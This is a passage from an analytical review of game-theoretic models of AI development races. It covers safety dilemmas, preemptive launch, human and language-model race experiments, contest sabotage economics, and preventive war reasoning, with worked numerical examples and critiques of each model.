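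When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so a pair of UNSAFE developers earn their prize at a faster rate because they finish sooner. If each member of a SAFE pair gets 1, each member of an UNSAFE pair gets *s*(1 − *r*), where *s* is how many times faster UNSAFE developers are and *r* is the risk of a setback. An UNSAFE developer paired with a SAFE one wins the whole prize instead of half, so it gets 2*s*(1 − *r*) and the SAFE one gets nothing. The table shows these payoffs for an *s* of 1.5.

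| Risk of a setback | Both SAFE | Both UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | UNSAFE |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | UNSAFE |
| 70% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | UNSAFE |
| 80% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | SAFE |

A population of SAFE developers does better than one of UNSAFE developers if 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *r*), which means that

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But imitation favours the strategy that earns more in an evenly mixed population. There SAFE developers average 1/2 and UNSAFE ones 3*s*(1 − *r*)/2, so safety spreads only if

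*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* at 1.5, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, UNSAFE development spreads and the developers gain from it. Above 78%, SAFE development spreads on its own. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where UNSAFE development spreads although everyone would earn more if all were SAFE. At a risk of 60%, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, they form a stag hunt, but UNSAFE development still spreads because a SAFE developer does so badly against an UNSAFE partner.

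Some developers in the model are conditionally safe. They begin SAFE and then copy their partner's last move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games. This helps little in a short race, because a developer that copies an UNSAFE partner one round late stays behind to the end. In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the prize, so losing one round matters little and both SAFE strategies do better. At a setback risk of 60%, UNSAFE development takes over in short races and the SAFE strategies take over in long ones. When the race is long and the risk is low, developers can even reduce their own earnings by being too careful. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the dilemma zone and may do harm where taking risks is beneficial.

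That conclusion depends on a measure of welfare that counts only the developers' payoffs. The results held in an extended model where setbacks also hurt the other developers in the race, but the worst that can happen is still that a developer loses what it has earned, and nobody outside the race suffers. If a failure could kill bystanders, a 20% risk would hardly count as favourable to innovation just because the developers gained on average. The more widely applicable finding is that UNSAFE development can spread at risks well above the level at which it stops benefiting the group.

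### When a larger disaster does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of a severe disaster may not stop a race, because a project that holds back will still suffer the disaster if its rival goes ahead. By "preemption," Tan means premature launch.

Let *V* be the value of the technology if it works, π the probability that it does, *I* the cost of launching it, and *D* the loss that each side suffers if it causes a disaster. *S* is the share of *V* that goes to the second mover. The project that launches first can expect

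(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the one that comes second can expect

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The disaster term *D* appears in both lines, so it cancels when a project compares them. The advantage of going first is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*, however large *D* is.

If *V* is 10, π is 0.8, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, and the second mover gains nothing from the launch, the first mover can expect −13 and the second −20. Each would prefer that nobody launched, which would give both 0, but would rather launch than let the other do so. If *D* rises to 1,000, the payoffs become −193 and −200, and going first is still better by 7.

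In this example, launching is better than coming second once *V* exceeds 1.25, but with a *D* of 100, launching is not worthwhile in itself until *V* reaches 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". It widens as *D* grows, because a worse disaster raises the upper limit but not the lower one.

The algebra is right, but it compares launching with only one alternative, in which the rival launches instead and its product is just as dangerous. If the rival might also hold back, the disaster term no longer cancels out. Suppose a project that waits faces a probability *q* that its rival will launch, and both get 0 if neither launches. Waiting is then worth −20*q* in the example, and launching is better only if *q* is above 65%. With a *D* of 1,000, the threshold rises to 96.5%. A larger disaster therefore does deter a launch unless each side is nearly sure that the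 other will launch.

Tan argues that the race is already under way and that each side should take the other's acceleration for granted. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the rivals choose before the race begins and restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Assuming that the rival will launch may be reasonable in the last days of a race, but earlier on, whether it will launch is what each side most needs to find out. Waiting also has some value even if the rival is sure to launch eventually, because a rival that launches later has had more time for safety research, which makes a disaster less likely in Tan's own model.

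The assumption that the second mover gets almost nothing is also doubtful. Tan bases it on the view that AGI would let its owner dominate the loser militarily, politically and economically. Fearon and others doubt that AI would bring such a decisive lead. Patent races are a poor guide here because the law gives the winner an exclusive right, and nothing similar guarantees one to the first developer of AGI.

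Relaxing this assumption alone does not end the danger. If the second mover gets a quarter of the value, the advantage of going first is still 3, down from 7. Under Tan's formula, the second mover would have to get 49% in this example for rivals never to launch before launching is worthwhile for the two of them together. A smaller share still helps when neither side is sure whether the other will launch. If that share is a quarter, a project has to be 83% sure that its rival will launch before launching is the better choice, up from 65%.

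Tan also considers projects that think they are safer than their rivals. Such a project adds a "saviour premium", *D* times the difference in safety, to the advantage of going first. If *D* is 100 and a project puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the advantage rises from 7 to 17. The people most afraid of a disaster then have the strongest reason to hurry, and both sides can reason this way although they cannot both be right. If the project instead put its rival's chance of success at 90%, the advantage would fall to −3 and it would prefer to come second.

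Tan expects that a serious but survivable accident would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain. But that depends on what each side believes about the other. If the accident frightened both governments, and each knew the other was frightened, each might become less sure that its rival would launch.

A game-theoretic paper on the United States and China finds, more hopefully, that large shared risks can give rivals a reason to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might come with a breakthrough, and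 finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is notable because repetition often helps rivals cooperate. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation. The two countries then have an interest in stopping others from acquiring the technology.

Root and Tan can both be right. Each country has a reason to show restraint if restraint by both would reduce the shared risk, but it gains very little from restraint if it expects the other to press on. In Root's model, unlike the others in this section, the countries can also damage each other's work.

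### The race game with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of Han's race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

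At the end of the game, a winner or tied player risked losing everything they had earned in it. The probability of this was the treatment's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds of a 90% race had a 45% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no risk and kept their small earnings.

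Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, also did not predict what they did in the race.

The scoring may explain part of the first result. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose Safe, each gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once against such a rival wins the whole prize, unless the risk taken causes its loss. Allowing for that chance, the player's expected score is 99 points if the maximum risk is 90%, and 103 if it is 60%. Like the 2013 model, the game gives the entire prize to whoever is ahead, however narrowly, so a single Unsafe move is a good bet in every treatment. The maximum risk matters much more for people who choose Unsafe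 often, and many participants did, even at 90%. The scoring therefore does not fully explain why participants responded so little to the difference in maximum risk.

The main results came from post hoc analysis. The best predictor of a person's choice was the rival's previous choice. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

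The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates add up to a slight effect in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these results shows cause and effect, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

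They also fitted an evolutionary model to the data. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reconstruction of that model, at its standard settings, predicts unsafe play in 99% of choices at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People showed no such drop. The model fits their behaviour best when its players hardly respond to payoffs and often switch strategy at random, so the fit does little to explain why people chose as they did.

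Even so, the experiment addresses one weakness of the one-shot models by showing that people respond to what their rival has just done, which can spread restraint as well as recklessness. It also suggests that a race can produce risky behaviour without attracting natural risk-takers. It is much weaker evidence of how a company or government would act with billions at stake, after months of internal argument and under regulatory scrutiny. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger other people, as a real developer might.

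### The race game with language models

Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and their co-authors also had large language models play the race, using the same two-player game and an added version for three to five players. A language model can give a properly formatted answer without understanding the game, so they first tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, understood it. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up the payoff of a single round without error. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race from past rounds only 37% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17%.

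The comparison with people used seven other models and covered the first five rounds. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models. Five of the seven were small "nano" or "Flash" versions, so the word "frontier" in the paper's full title doesn't describe most of them well.

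Players with similar averages can play very differently. Pham and colleagues grouped 760 individual records by their sequences of moves and found eleven groups, with people in all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's records fell into two groups, as did nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Using one of these models as a stand-in for human developers would therefore miss most of the variety in how people race, including the unusually reckless players who might matter most.

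The models' choices also depended on how the prompt presented the game. Showing the Qwen model the immediate consequences of each move raised its rate of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters and put the same rules in different stories, the rate differed by up to 34 percentage points between stories. The model also did badly on a comprehension test for that version, so these numbers probably reflect its response to the wording more than any judgement about risk.

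Adding players did not have a consistent effect. When the prompt for a race with three to five companies did not describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time whatever its position. When the prompt gave GPT-5-nano's executive a strong appetite for risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

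## Why rivals sabotage each other

In the race games that people and language models played, a player could get ahead only by moving faster. Economists who study contests also ask when a player would rather hold a rival back. Most of their work is about employees competing for promotion, but the reasoning applies wherever a prize goes to whoever does best.

### When rank decides the reward

If an employer promotes whoever produces more, an employee improves their chances as much by lowering a colleague's output by one unit as by raising their own by the same amount. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, used this to explain why a firm may benefit from keeping salaries close together, even if its best workers resent it.

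Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, sets out a version with two players. Each chooses an amount of productive effort, *a*, and an amount of sabotage, *b*. Player 1's output is

*a*₁ − *b*₂ + luck,

and player 2's is *a*₂ − *b*₁ + luck. Player 1 therefore wins if (*a*₁ + *b*₁) − (*a*₂ + *b*₂) is greater than player 2's advantage in luck. Only the sum of a player's effort and sabotage affects its chance of winning, so it will favour whichever is cheaper.

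Let *G* be the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's, and let *f* be the amount by which one more unit of either activity raises a player's chance of winning when the two are level. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey with the same main title as Amegashie's, give the general condition for how much sabotage a player chooses. For two evenly matched players it becomes

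*fG* = cost of one more unit of sabotage,

and the same holds for effort. If each further unit costs more than the last, a wider gap brings more of both.

Whether the employer gains depends on which grows faster. The table shows what each player does if *f* is 0.1, effort costs *a*³/3 and sabotage costs 2*b*².

| Prize gap | Effort | Sabotage | Output after sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
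| 40 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 160 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Output rises as the prize gap widens to 40. Beyond that, the extra sabotage destroys more than the extra effort produces, so Lazear's advice to narrow the gap is sound. With other costs, the turning point could be elsewhere or might not exist, because a narrower gap also reduces effort.

*Racing to the Precipice* uses "enmity" to mean how much worse it is for a team if a rival wins than if it wins itself. Anything that lowers enmity, such as a promise to share the winnings, should therefore reduce the temptation both to sabotage rivals and to cut precautions.

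The relationship between the prize and sabotage is less simple in some models. In Kong-Pin Chen's 2003 model, the amount of sabotage does not depend on the prize, though both surveys attribute this to restrictive assumptions. In Amegashie's 2012 two-stage model, players do no sabotage while the prize is small. Once the prize passes a threshold, their productive effort stops growing and further increases in the prize lead only to more sabotage. If a race for lasting dominance worked like this model, its prize would be far above the threshold.

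### Fewer rivals, more sabotage

*Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) studied lobbyists who can either promote their own cause or undermine a particular competitor. Konrad concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, more likely when there are few contestants, because damage to one competitor helps all the others as well as the saboteur.

A simple formula shows the size of the effect. Suppose a contestant's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance,

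*P*₁ = *y*₁ / (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ),

and that all *n* contestants start with the same performance, *y*. A small improvement in a contestant's own performance raises its chance by (*n* − 1)/(*n*²*y*) per unit. Lowering one rival's performance raises it by only 1/(*n*²*y*) per unit. Effort is thus *n* − 1 times as effective as sabotage, which makes them equal with two contestants and effort four times as effective with five. The victim's loss is the same size as the gain it would have made from an equal improvement, and the other *n* − 1 contestants divide it equally.

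A saboteur that halves one rival's performance raises its own chance of winning from 50% to 67% in a contest of two, but only from 20% to 22% in a contest of five. In the larger contest, the three bystanders each gain as much as the saboteur, without the expense or the risk of getting caught. In Konrad's model, no one commits sabotage when there are enough contestants.

With more rivals, a project has less reason to sabotage any one of them but usually more reason to cut corners, so this argument is compatible with the common finding that more teams mean less safety. A saboteur shares the benefit with its other rivals, while a team that drops a precaution improves its position against every rival and keeps the whole benefit. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, merging five teams into two would usually make the race safer. By Konrad's argument, it would also raise the share of the victim's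 loss that a saboteur gains from a quarter to the whole. Only a merger into a single project removes both problems.

Only the number of serious rivals matters. If one project is so far ahead that beating it would mean winning, a challenger needs to consider only that project, however many others have entered. The argument also assumes that sabotage hits one rival at a time. A saboteur with its own supplier would avoid this drawback by damaging a supplier that all its rivals share.

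Experiments have hardly tested Konrad's prediction. Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch found in 2008 that the size of a laboratory tournament made no difference to the amount of sabotage. But Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that an act of sabotage in that experiment reduced every opponent's output, so there were no bystanders to share the gain. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the prediction.

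### The strongest rival as the target

When several rivals compete, the most able usually has the most to fear. Martin Shubik noticed in 1954 that the best shot in a three-way duel may not be the most likely to survive, because the other two have reason to shoot at him first. Later models of sabotage give the same result. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that very able contestants may therefore refuse to enter, and that those who do enter may hold back early on to avoid taking a lead that would make them a target.

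There are exceptions. In Oliver Gürtler's model of a contest between two teams, saboteurs target the other team's weakest member because the strong members' work depends on that person's contribution. In Amegashie and Marco Runkel's model, players can sabotage only a possible future opponent, and the most able player may be the only one to do so because it has the most to gain from reaching the next round.

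A contest organizer can protect a leader by keeping interim results secret. In laboratory contests among three people, Gürtler and two colleagues found that participants who led at the start of the last round suffered more sabotage. They also found that concealing who was ahead led people to work harder in the early rounds. A leading technology project has the same reason to hide its progress, to avoid sabotage, though secrecy would also hide any restraint it showed.

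### Evidence from laboratories and sport

Saboteurs rarely leave records, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. In an early experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005), groups of four people competed as employees. In some groups a fifth participant acted as employer and set the prizes, while in others the experimenters set them. Both effort and sabotage increased with the winner's prize. Sabotage was also more common when the employer had chosen low prizes than when the experimenters had set the same low prizes, which suggests that some participants were punishing a stingy employer as well as trying to win.

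In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) ran repeated tournaments and found more effort and more sabotage when the wage gap was wider. Participants sabotaged each other less when the instructions used the word "sabotage". Talking to the employer also reduced sabotage if the two sides agreed on a narrower wage gap in return for more output. Employers chose tournaments more often when sabotage was impossible.

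In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) had participants do real clerical work, paid either by the piece or through a tournament, and varied whether participants' assessments of one another's work could affect the outcome. When they could, a participant could sabotage a competitor by underreporting the quantity or quality of that person's work, and lost nothing by doing so. The tournament encouraged such sabotage, and it increased effort only when participants had no opportunity for it. The tournament also encouraged haste. Carpenter and colleagues' 2007 working paper reports that the work, which an independent auditor rated for quality, became more slipshod.

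Rivals sabotage each other for prestige as well as money. Gary Charness and two colleagues paid people a fixed wage but told some of them how they ranked. Knowing their rank was enough to make people work harder. When they could pay to spoil others' work, some did, and effort fell. Reducing the financial prize in a technology race might therefore leave a good deal of rivalry over prestige.

Sport provides evidence from outside the laboratory, if a foul counts as sabotage. Amegashie describes a study by Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues of 1,422 fights at judo world championships. After a 2009 rule change let fighters commit one minor offence without a penalty, such offences increased considerably. Weaker fighters were more likely to commit them, usually against stronger ones. Spanish football increased the reward for a win from two points to three. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta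 found that teams then fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls.

Interference also seems to be more common in close contests. Alasdair Brown and Subhasish Chowdhury examined 9,646 British horse races from 2010, a year with 2,564 allegations of interference and 847 guilty verdicts. Jockeys were substantially more likely to interfere with other horses in handicap races, where better horses carry heavier weights to even out the field. This fits the theory, because *f* is largest when contestants are level and a small amount of damage can decide the result.

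The evidence supports Lazear's prediction about the prize gap well, at least in direction, but it is little help in estimating how much sabotage to expect between technology projects. A foul happens in front of a referee and sets its victim back a few seconds or points, whereas a project that damages a rival's laboratory could delay that rival by months and might never be accused.

### Adding sabotage to the race model

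The race model with public information can be used to examine how sabotage affects safety as well as who wins. The following extension is an original illustration, not part of Armstrong and colleagues' paper.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.0 and an enmity of 1. The leader's safety level equals its lead, 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. Now suppose either team can reduce the other's capability before they choose their safety levels, and both can see the result.

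| Sabotage | Lead afterwards | Risk of disaster | Payoff to original leader | Payoff to original follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 40% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Follower sets leader back by 0.4 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Follower sets leader back by 0.8 | 0.2, for the original follower | 80% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Leader sets follower back by 0.4 | 1.0 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Each sets the other back by 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.6 | 0 |

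The follower can double the risk without gaining anything. Setting the leader back by 0.4 narrows the gap, but the leader still wins, with a much less safe product. If enmity were 0.5, the follower would harm itself. The sabotage would lead the leader to cut its safety level from the maximum to 0.4, lowering the follower's payoff from 0.5 to 0.2. The follower would have to set the leader back by more than 0.85 to benefit.

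If the follower secretly sets the leader back by 0.4, the leader still chooses a safety level of 0.6, which now gives it a score of only 0.6. The follower can beat this score by choosing a safety level just under 0.4, which raises its payoff from 0 to about 0.4 and the risk of disaster to about 60%. If luck also affected the outcome, the follower would have a motive to do even damage too small to put it in the lead, since any narrowing of the gap would improve its chance of winning.

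When the leader sabotages a rival, it gains and the race becomes safer. But if the contest models and the judo results are a guide, weaker contestants tend to attack stronger ones, which narrows the gap and creates the kind of close contest in which more interference is likely. One restraint appears in a model by Matthias Kräkel, in which players decide whether to help or sabotage each other before they choose their effort. A player may refrain from sabotage, or even help its opponent, to avoid a close and therefore exhausting contest.

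The last row of the table depends on there being only two teams. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.8 makes no difference at first. But if the first two each set the other back by 0.4, their capabilities fall to 1.2 and 0.6, and the third team becomes the runner-up. The lead is then 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%.

This illustration leaves out the resources that sabotage requires. If an operation that sets the follower back by 0.4 uses up 0.1 of the leader's own capability, the lead becomes 0.9 and a 10% risk remains. The illustration also leaves out retaliation, which could return the teams to their original lead with fewer resources on both sides, or start a wider conflict. Nor does it include time. A team that damages its rival may gain months, which it could use for safety research or to get further ahead. Equal damage to both teams doesn't change the risk in the model, but it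 could make a real race safer if researchers used the delay to learn how to control the technology.

This last possibility complicates the usual view that sabotage is wasteful. In most contest models, effort produces something valuable, so discouraging it does harm. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that the prospect of sabotage can be beneficial if the effort is useless, as it may be in lobbying, because it may deter people from wasting resources. Similarly, if speed makes a technology dangerous, fear of sabotage might do some good by making a race less attractive. But Konrad found that the possibility of sabotage can also increase lobbying effort, so deterrence is not assured.

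### Two nations that build and degrade

Real sabotage would act on people, machines and supplies, not on a single number called capability. In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), Timothy Clancy of the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, trace how this could work between states. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies.

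The model is a causal loop diagram, which shows which factors increase or reduce others, but not by how much. It starts with cabinets of specialised processors, which are grouped into data centres that together make up a nation's total computing power. To expand that power, a nation needs processors, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. As it expands, it runs short of one of these and invests in more, but the new supply arrives only after a delay. The delays differ, so a nation with plenty of processors may have to wait for the electricity or water to run them. If the supply doesn't come, growth levels off.

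The diagram also includes the nation's rival. If a nation sees the rival's AI as a threat, it puts more of its own resources into AI. The rival has reason to do the same, and also to degrade the resources the first nation's growth depends on. The model is symmetrical, so each nation has to decide how much to build up its own AI and how much to damage the other's resources. Clancy and Naugle include physical attack, cyber operations, information campaigns, economic coercion and diplomacy among the means of doing that damage. They propose measuring the results by a nation's computing power, its number of leading AI models, and the share of each that it controls.

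The race models leave out that a project's capability depends on physical supplies that others can reach, and that damage lasts until the victim can replace what it lost. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that one American site, built for Anthropic by Amazon in Indiana, draws an estimated 751 megawatts. A nation can't easily hide or move such a site. Clancy and Naugle point out that Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. That shows such buildings are vulnerable in a war, but not that states will attack them to win a technology race, since Iran was not competing with Amazon to build advanced AI.

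For now, the diagram is most useful for showing what rivals might fight over. It can't show when sabotage would be worthwhile, because it assigns no numbers to the value of winning, the resources an attack would take or the likely response. It also leaves out safety levels, so it can't show whether weakening a rival would make a disaster more or less likely. Clancy and Naugle call the model preliminary and plan to turn it into a simulation. They also accept that their starting assumptions are open to debate, including that AI will become an instrument of national power over which states compete.

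### Lawful hindrance, and how firms differ from states

Several of the means in that model are sabotage only in a broader sense than damage by insiders, cyberattack or force. Contest economists also use the word broadly. Lazear's definition covers any costly action by which one worker reduces another's output, and the surveys also include refusing to share information and running negative advertisements. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention a campaign in which the soup maker Progresso drew attention to an additive in 95 of Campbell's soups, after which Campbell's American soup sales fell by 4% to 5%. In the 1890s, the head of the National Cash Register Company sent salesmen to follow his rivals' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders.

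The race model's equations are the same for lawful and unlawful means. An export control that sets a follower back by 0.4 changes the lead exactly as a cyberattack with the same effect would. In practice, the two differ in what they cost and how the target can respond. A government announces export controls, so the target knows who is responsible and can look for other suppliers, challenge the rule or bargain over it. A saboteur usually tries to remain unknown, so the victim may have to guess who did the damage and whether more is coming.

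The law discourages firms from sabotaging each other. A company that breaks into a competitor's systems risks prosecution and a claim for damages, and its own employees may report it. Contracts bind staff and suppliers who might otherwise help. All this raises the cost on the right-hand side of the condition for sabotage given earlier. An authority can also take the prize away from a contestant who cheated. Philip Curry and Steeve Mongrain found in a model of cheating that giving the forfeited prize to another contestant strengthens the deterrent, because honest contestants might receive it. Keeping rivals physically apart also helps prevent sabotage. According to Lazear, the American telephone company AT&T usually chose its president from its subsidiaries instead of its head office, where candidates had more opportunity to undermine one another.

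A firm that wants to slow a rival seldom needs to commit a crime. It can hire the rival's best people, buy up scarce equipment, refuse to share research or lobby for rules that the rival will find harder to meet. Economists call some of these tactics "raising rivals' costs". Competition law forbids some of them, particularly when a dominant firm uses them, but many are lawful.

States have more freedom to use force and secrecy than companies do. A government can authorise its own agencies to damage a foreign project, and no court can reliably compel it to stop or to pay damages. Chowdhury and Gürtler observe that a war has no organizer who sets the rules of the contest. Most of their remedies need an organizer to narrow the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes, punish offenders or control what contestants know about one another. Rival states would have to do these things themselves,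 by agreement or by threat. The law may also protect a private laboratory much better against a competitor in its own country than against a foreign government, which can attack it without answering to the courts that restrain its commercial rivals.

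## Attacking a rival's project before it succeeds

In the contest models, a project sabotages a rival to win. A government may also attack a foreign project because it fears what the rival will do with the finished technology. This preventive motive can lead to sabotage or war, and political scientists have studied it mainly as a cause of war.

### Why a bargain can fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle of why states fight anyway. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, the stronger would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would do damage worth 0.1 to each. War is then worth 0.5 to the stronger state and 0.3 to the weaker. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both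 than war.

Fearon argued that rational governments may fail to reach such a settlement because they disagree about who would win. Each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate. AI could make this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

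The commitment problem can cause a war even if the two sides agree about their current and future strength. A rising state would promise to keep to today's terms, since the promise might spare it a war while it is still weak. But the declining state knows that nothing will make its rival keep the promise, so it may prefer to fight while its odds are good.

Fearon also considered prizes that the two sides cannot divide. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that these are another case of the commitment problem. The rivals could avoid the destruction of a war by drawing lots for the prize, with odds that matched their chances of winning the war. They cannot rely on this because the loser of the draw could still fight. A decisive lead in AI might be such a prize. Two governments could in theory draw lots for the right to build the technology first, but the loser would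 have a strong reason to attack before the winner finished.

### A worked example

Suppose a declining state and a rising state have something worth 1 to divide today and again tomorrow. The rising state is building a technology that will be ready tomorrow. If they fight today, the declining state wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything in both periods. By tomorrow, the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen by Δ. War reduces each side's payoff by *c* whenever it happens, and a gain of 1 tomorrow is worth δ today.

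For the declining state, a war today is worth

*p* + δ*p* − *c*.

The most that the rising state can offer it today is everything, which is worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then, which is *p* − Δ − *c*. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(*p* − Δ − *c*).

Comparing the two shows that the declining state attacks, even if its rival offers it everything today, when

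δΔ > 1 − *p* + (1 − δ)*c*.

The left side is what it loses tomorrow by waiting. The right side is mostly 1 − *p*, the share of today's prize it gives up by gambling on a war instead of taking all of it. The last term is the small saving from delaying the cost of fighting.

If *p* is 0.6, *c* is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 0.46. If the fall is 0.3, peace is worth up to 1.18 to the declining state and war is worth 1.04, so the two states can reach a bargain. The rising state has to hand over at least 0.86 of today's prize. It will do so because that deal is worth 0.86 to it over both periods, compared with 0.66 for war. If the fall is 0.5, peace is worth at most 1.00 to the declining state, so no offer can prevent an attack.

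Limiting the model to two periods understates the importance of a lasting change in the balance of power. With infinitely many periods and a permanent fall, the left side of the condition would become δΔ/(1 − δ), and the threshold would drop from 0.46 to about 0.05. Even the most generous concessions today cannot make up for a large, permanent loss.

The speed of the change also matters. In the version of the model with no final period, a state attacks if it will lose 0.2 all at once. If it will instead lose 0.04 in each of five periods, it never attacks, because its rival can always offer enough to make up for the next small loss. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power are common to preventive wars and the other wars that commitment problems cause. In preemptive wars, for instance, a state that waits suddenly loses the advantage of striking first.

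Under this theory, the risk of attack therefore depends heavily on how quickly people expect AI to develop. If its military and economic effects spread over decades, rivals have time to adjust their bargains. The most dangerous case is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves and the balance of power changes within months. However, a fast enough change might be over before anyone could organize an attack.

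### Why sabotage is tempting when war is not

A state that goes to war risks everything it could have had today by agreement. A state that secretly damages its rival's project can keep its share and still have some chance of stopping the shift in power. Suppose sabotage costs *k* and stops the shift with probability *q*. It is better than leaving the rival alone when

δ*q*Δ > *k*.

If Δ is 0.3, *q* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.05, sabotage has an expected benefit of 0.081, which exceeds *k*, so it is worthwhile even though it fails 70% of the time. A fall of 0.3 is well below the 0.46 that would lead to war. With the same *q* and *k*, sabotage is worthwhile for any fall above 0.19.

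The table shows what each course is worth to the declining state if its rival offers it everything today.

| Fall in its chance of winning | Leave the rival alone | Sabotage | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

In the last row, war is better than leaving the rival alone, but sabotage is better than either. An easy method of sabotage can therefore prevent some wars, but it can also lead to attacks on projects that a state would otherwise have tolerated.

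A state needs to be more certain about the effects of a rival's technology to prefer war than to prefer sabotage. Suppose a declining state thinks the rival's project might reduce its chance of winning by 0.5 or might have no effect. It must put the probability of that reduction at 91% to prefer war to peace, but only at 37% to prefer sabotage to leaving the rival alone. If governments disagree about what AGI would do, or whether anyone can build it, the sceptical ones might still approve sabotage that they expected to be cheap and secret.

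But a saboteur can easily underestimate *k*, which has to include the risk of escalation as well as the operation itself. At a fall of 0.3, sabotage is better than leaving the rival alone by only 0.031. If sabotage could set off a nuclear war that meant a loss of ten times the prize for the saboteur, a chance of about 0.3% of such a war would cancel the gain. Sabotage may also only delay a project, as some past attacks on nuclear programmes did, and the attacker then faces the same decision with a better-guarded target.

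### What bargaining would change

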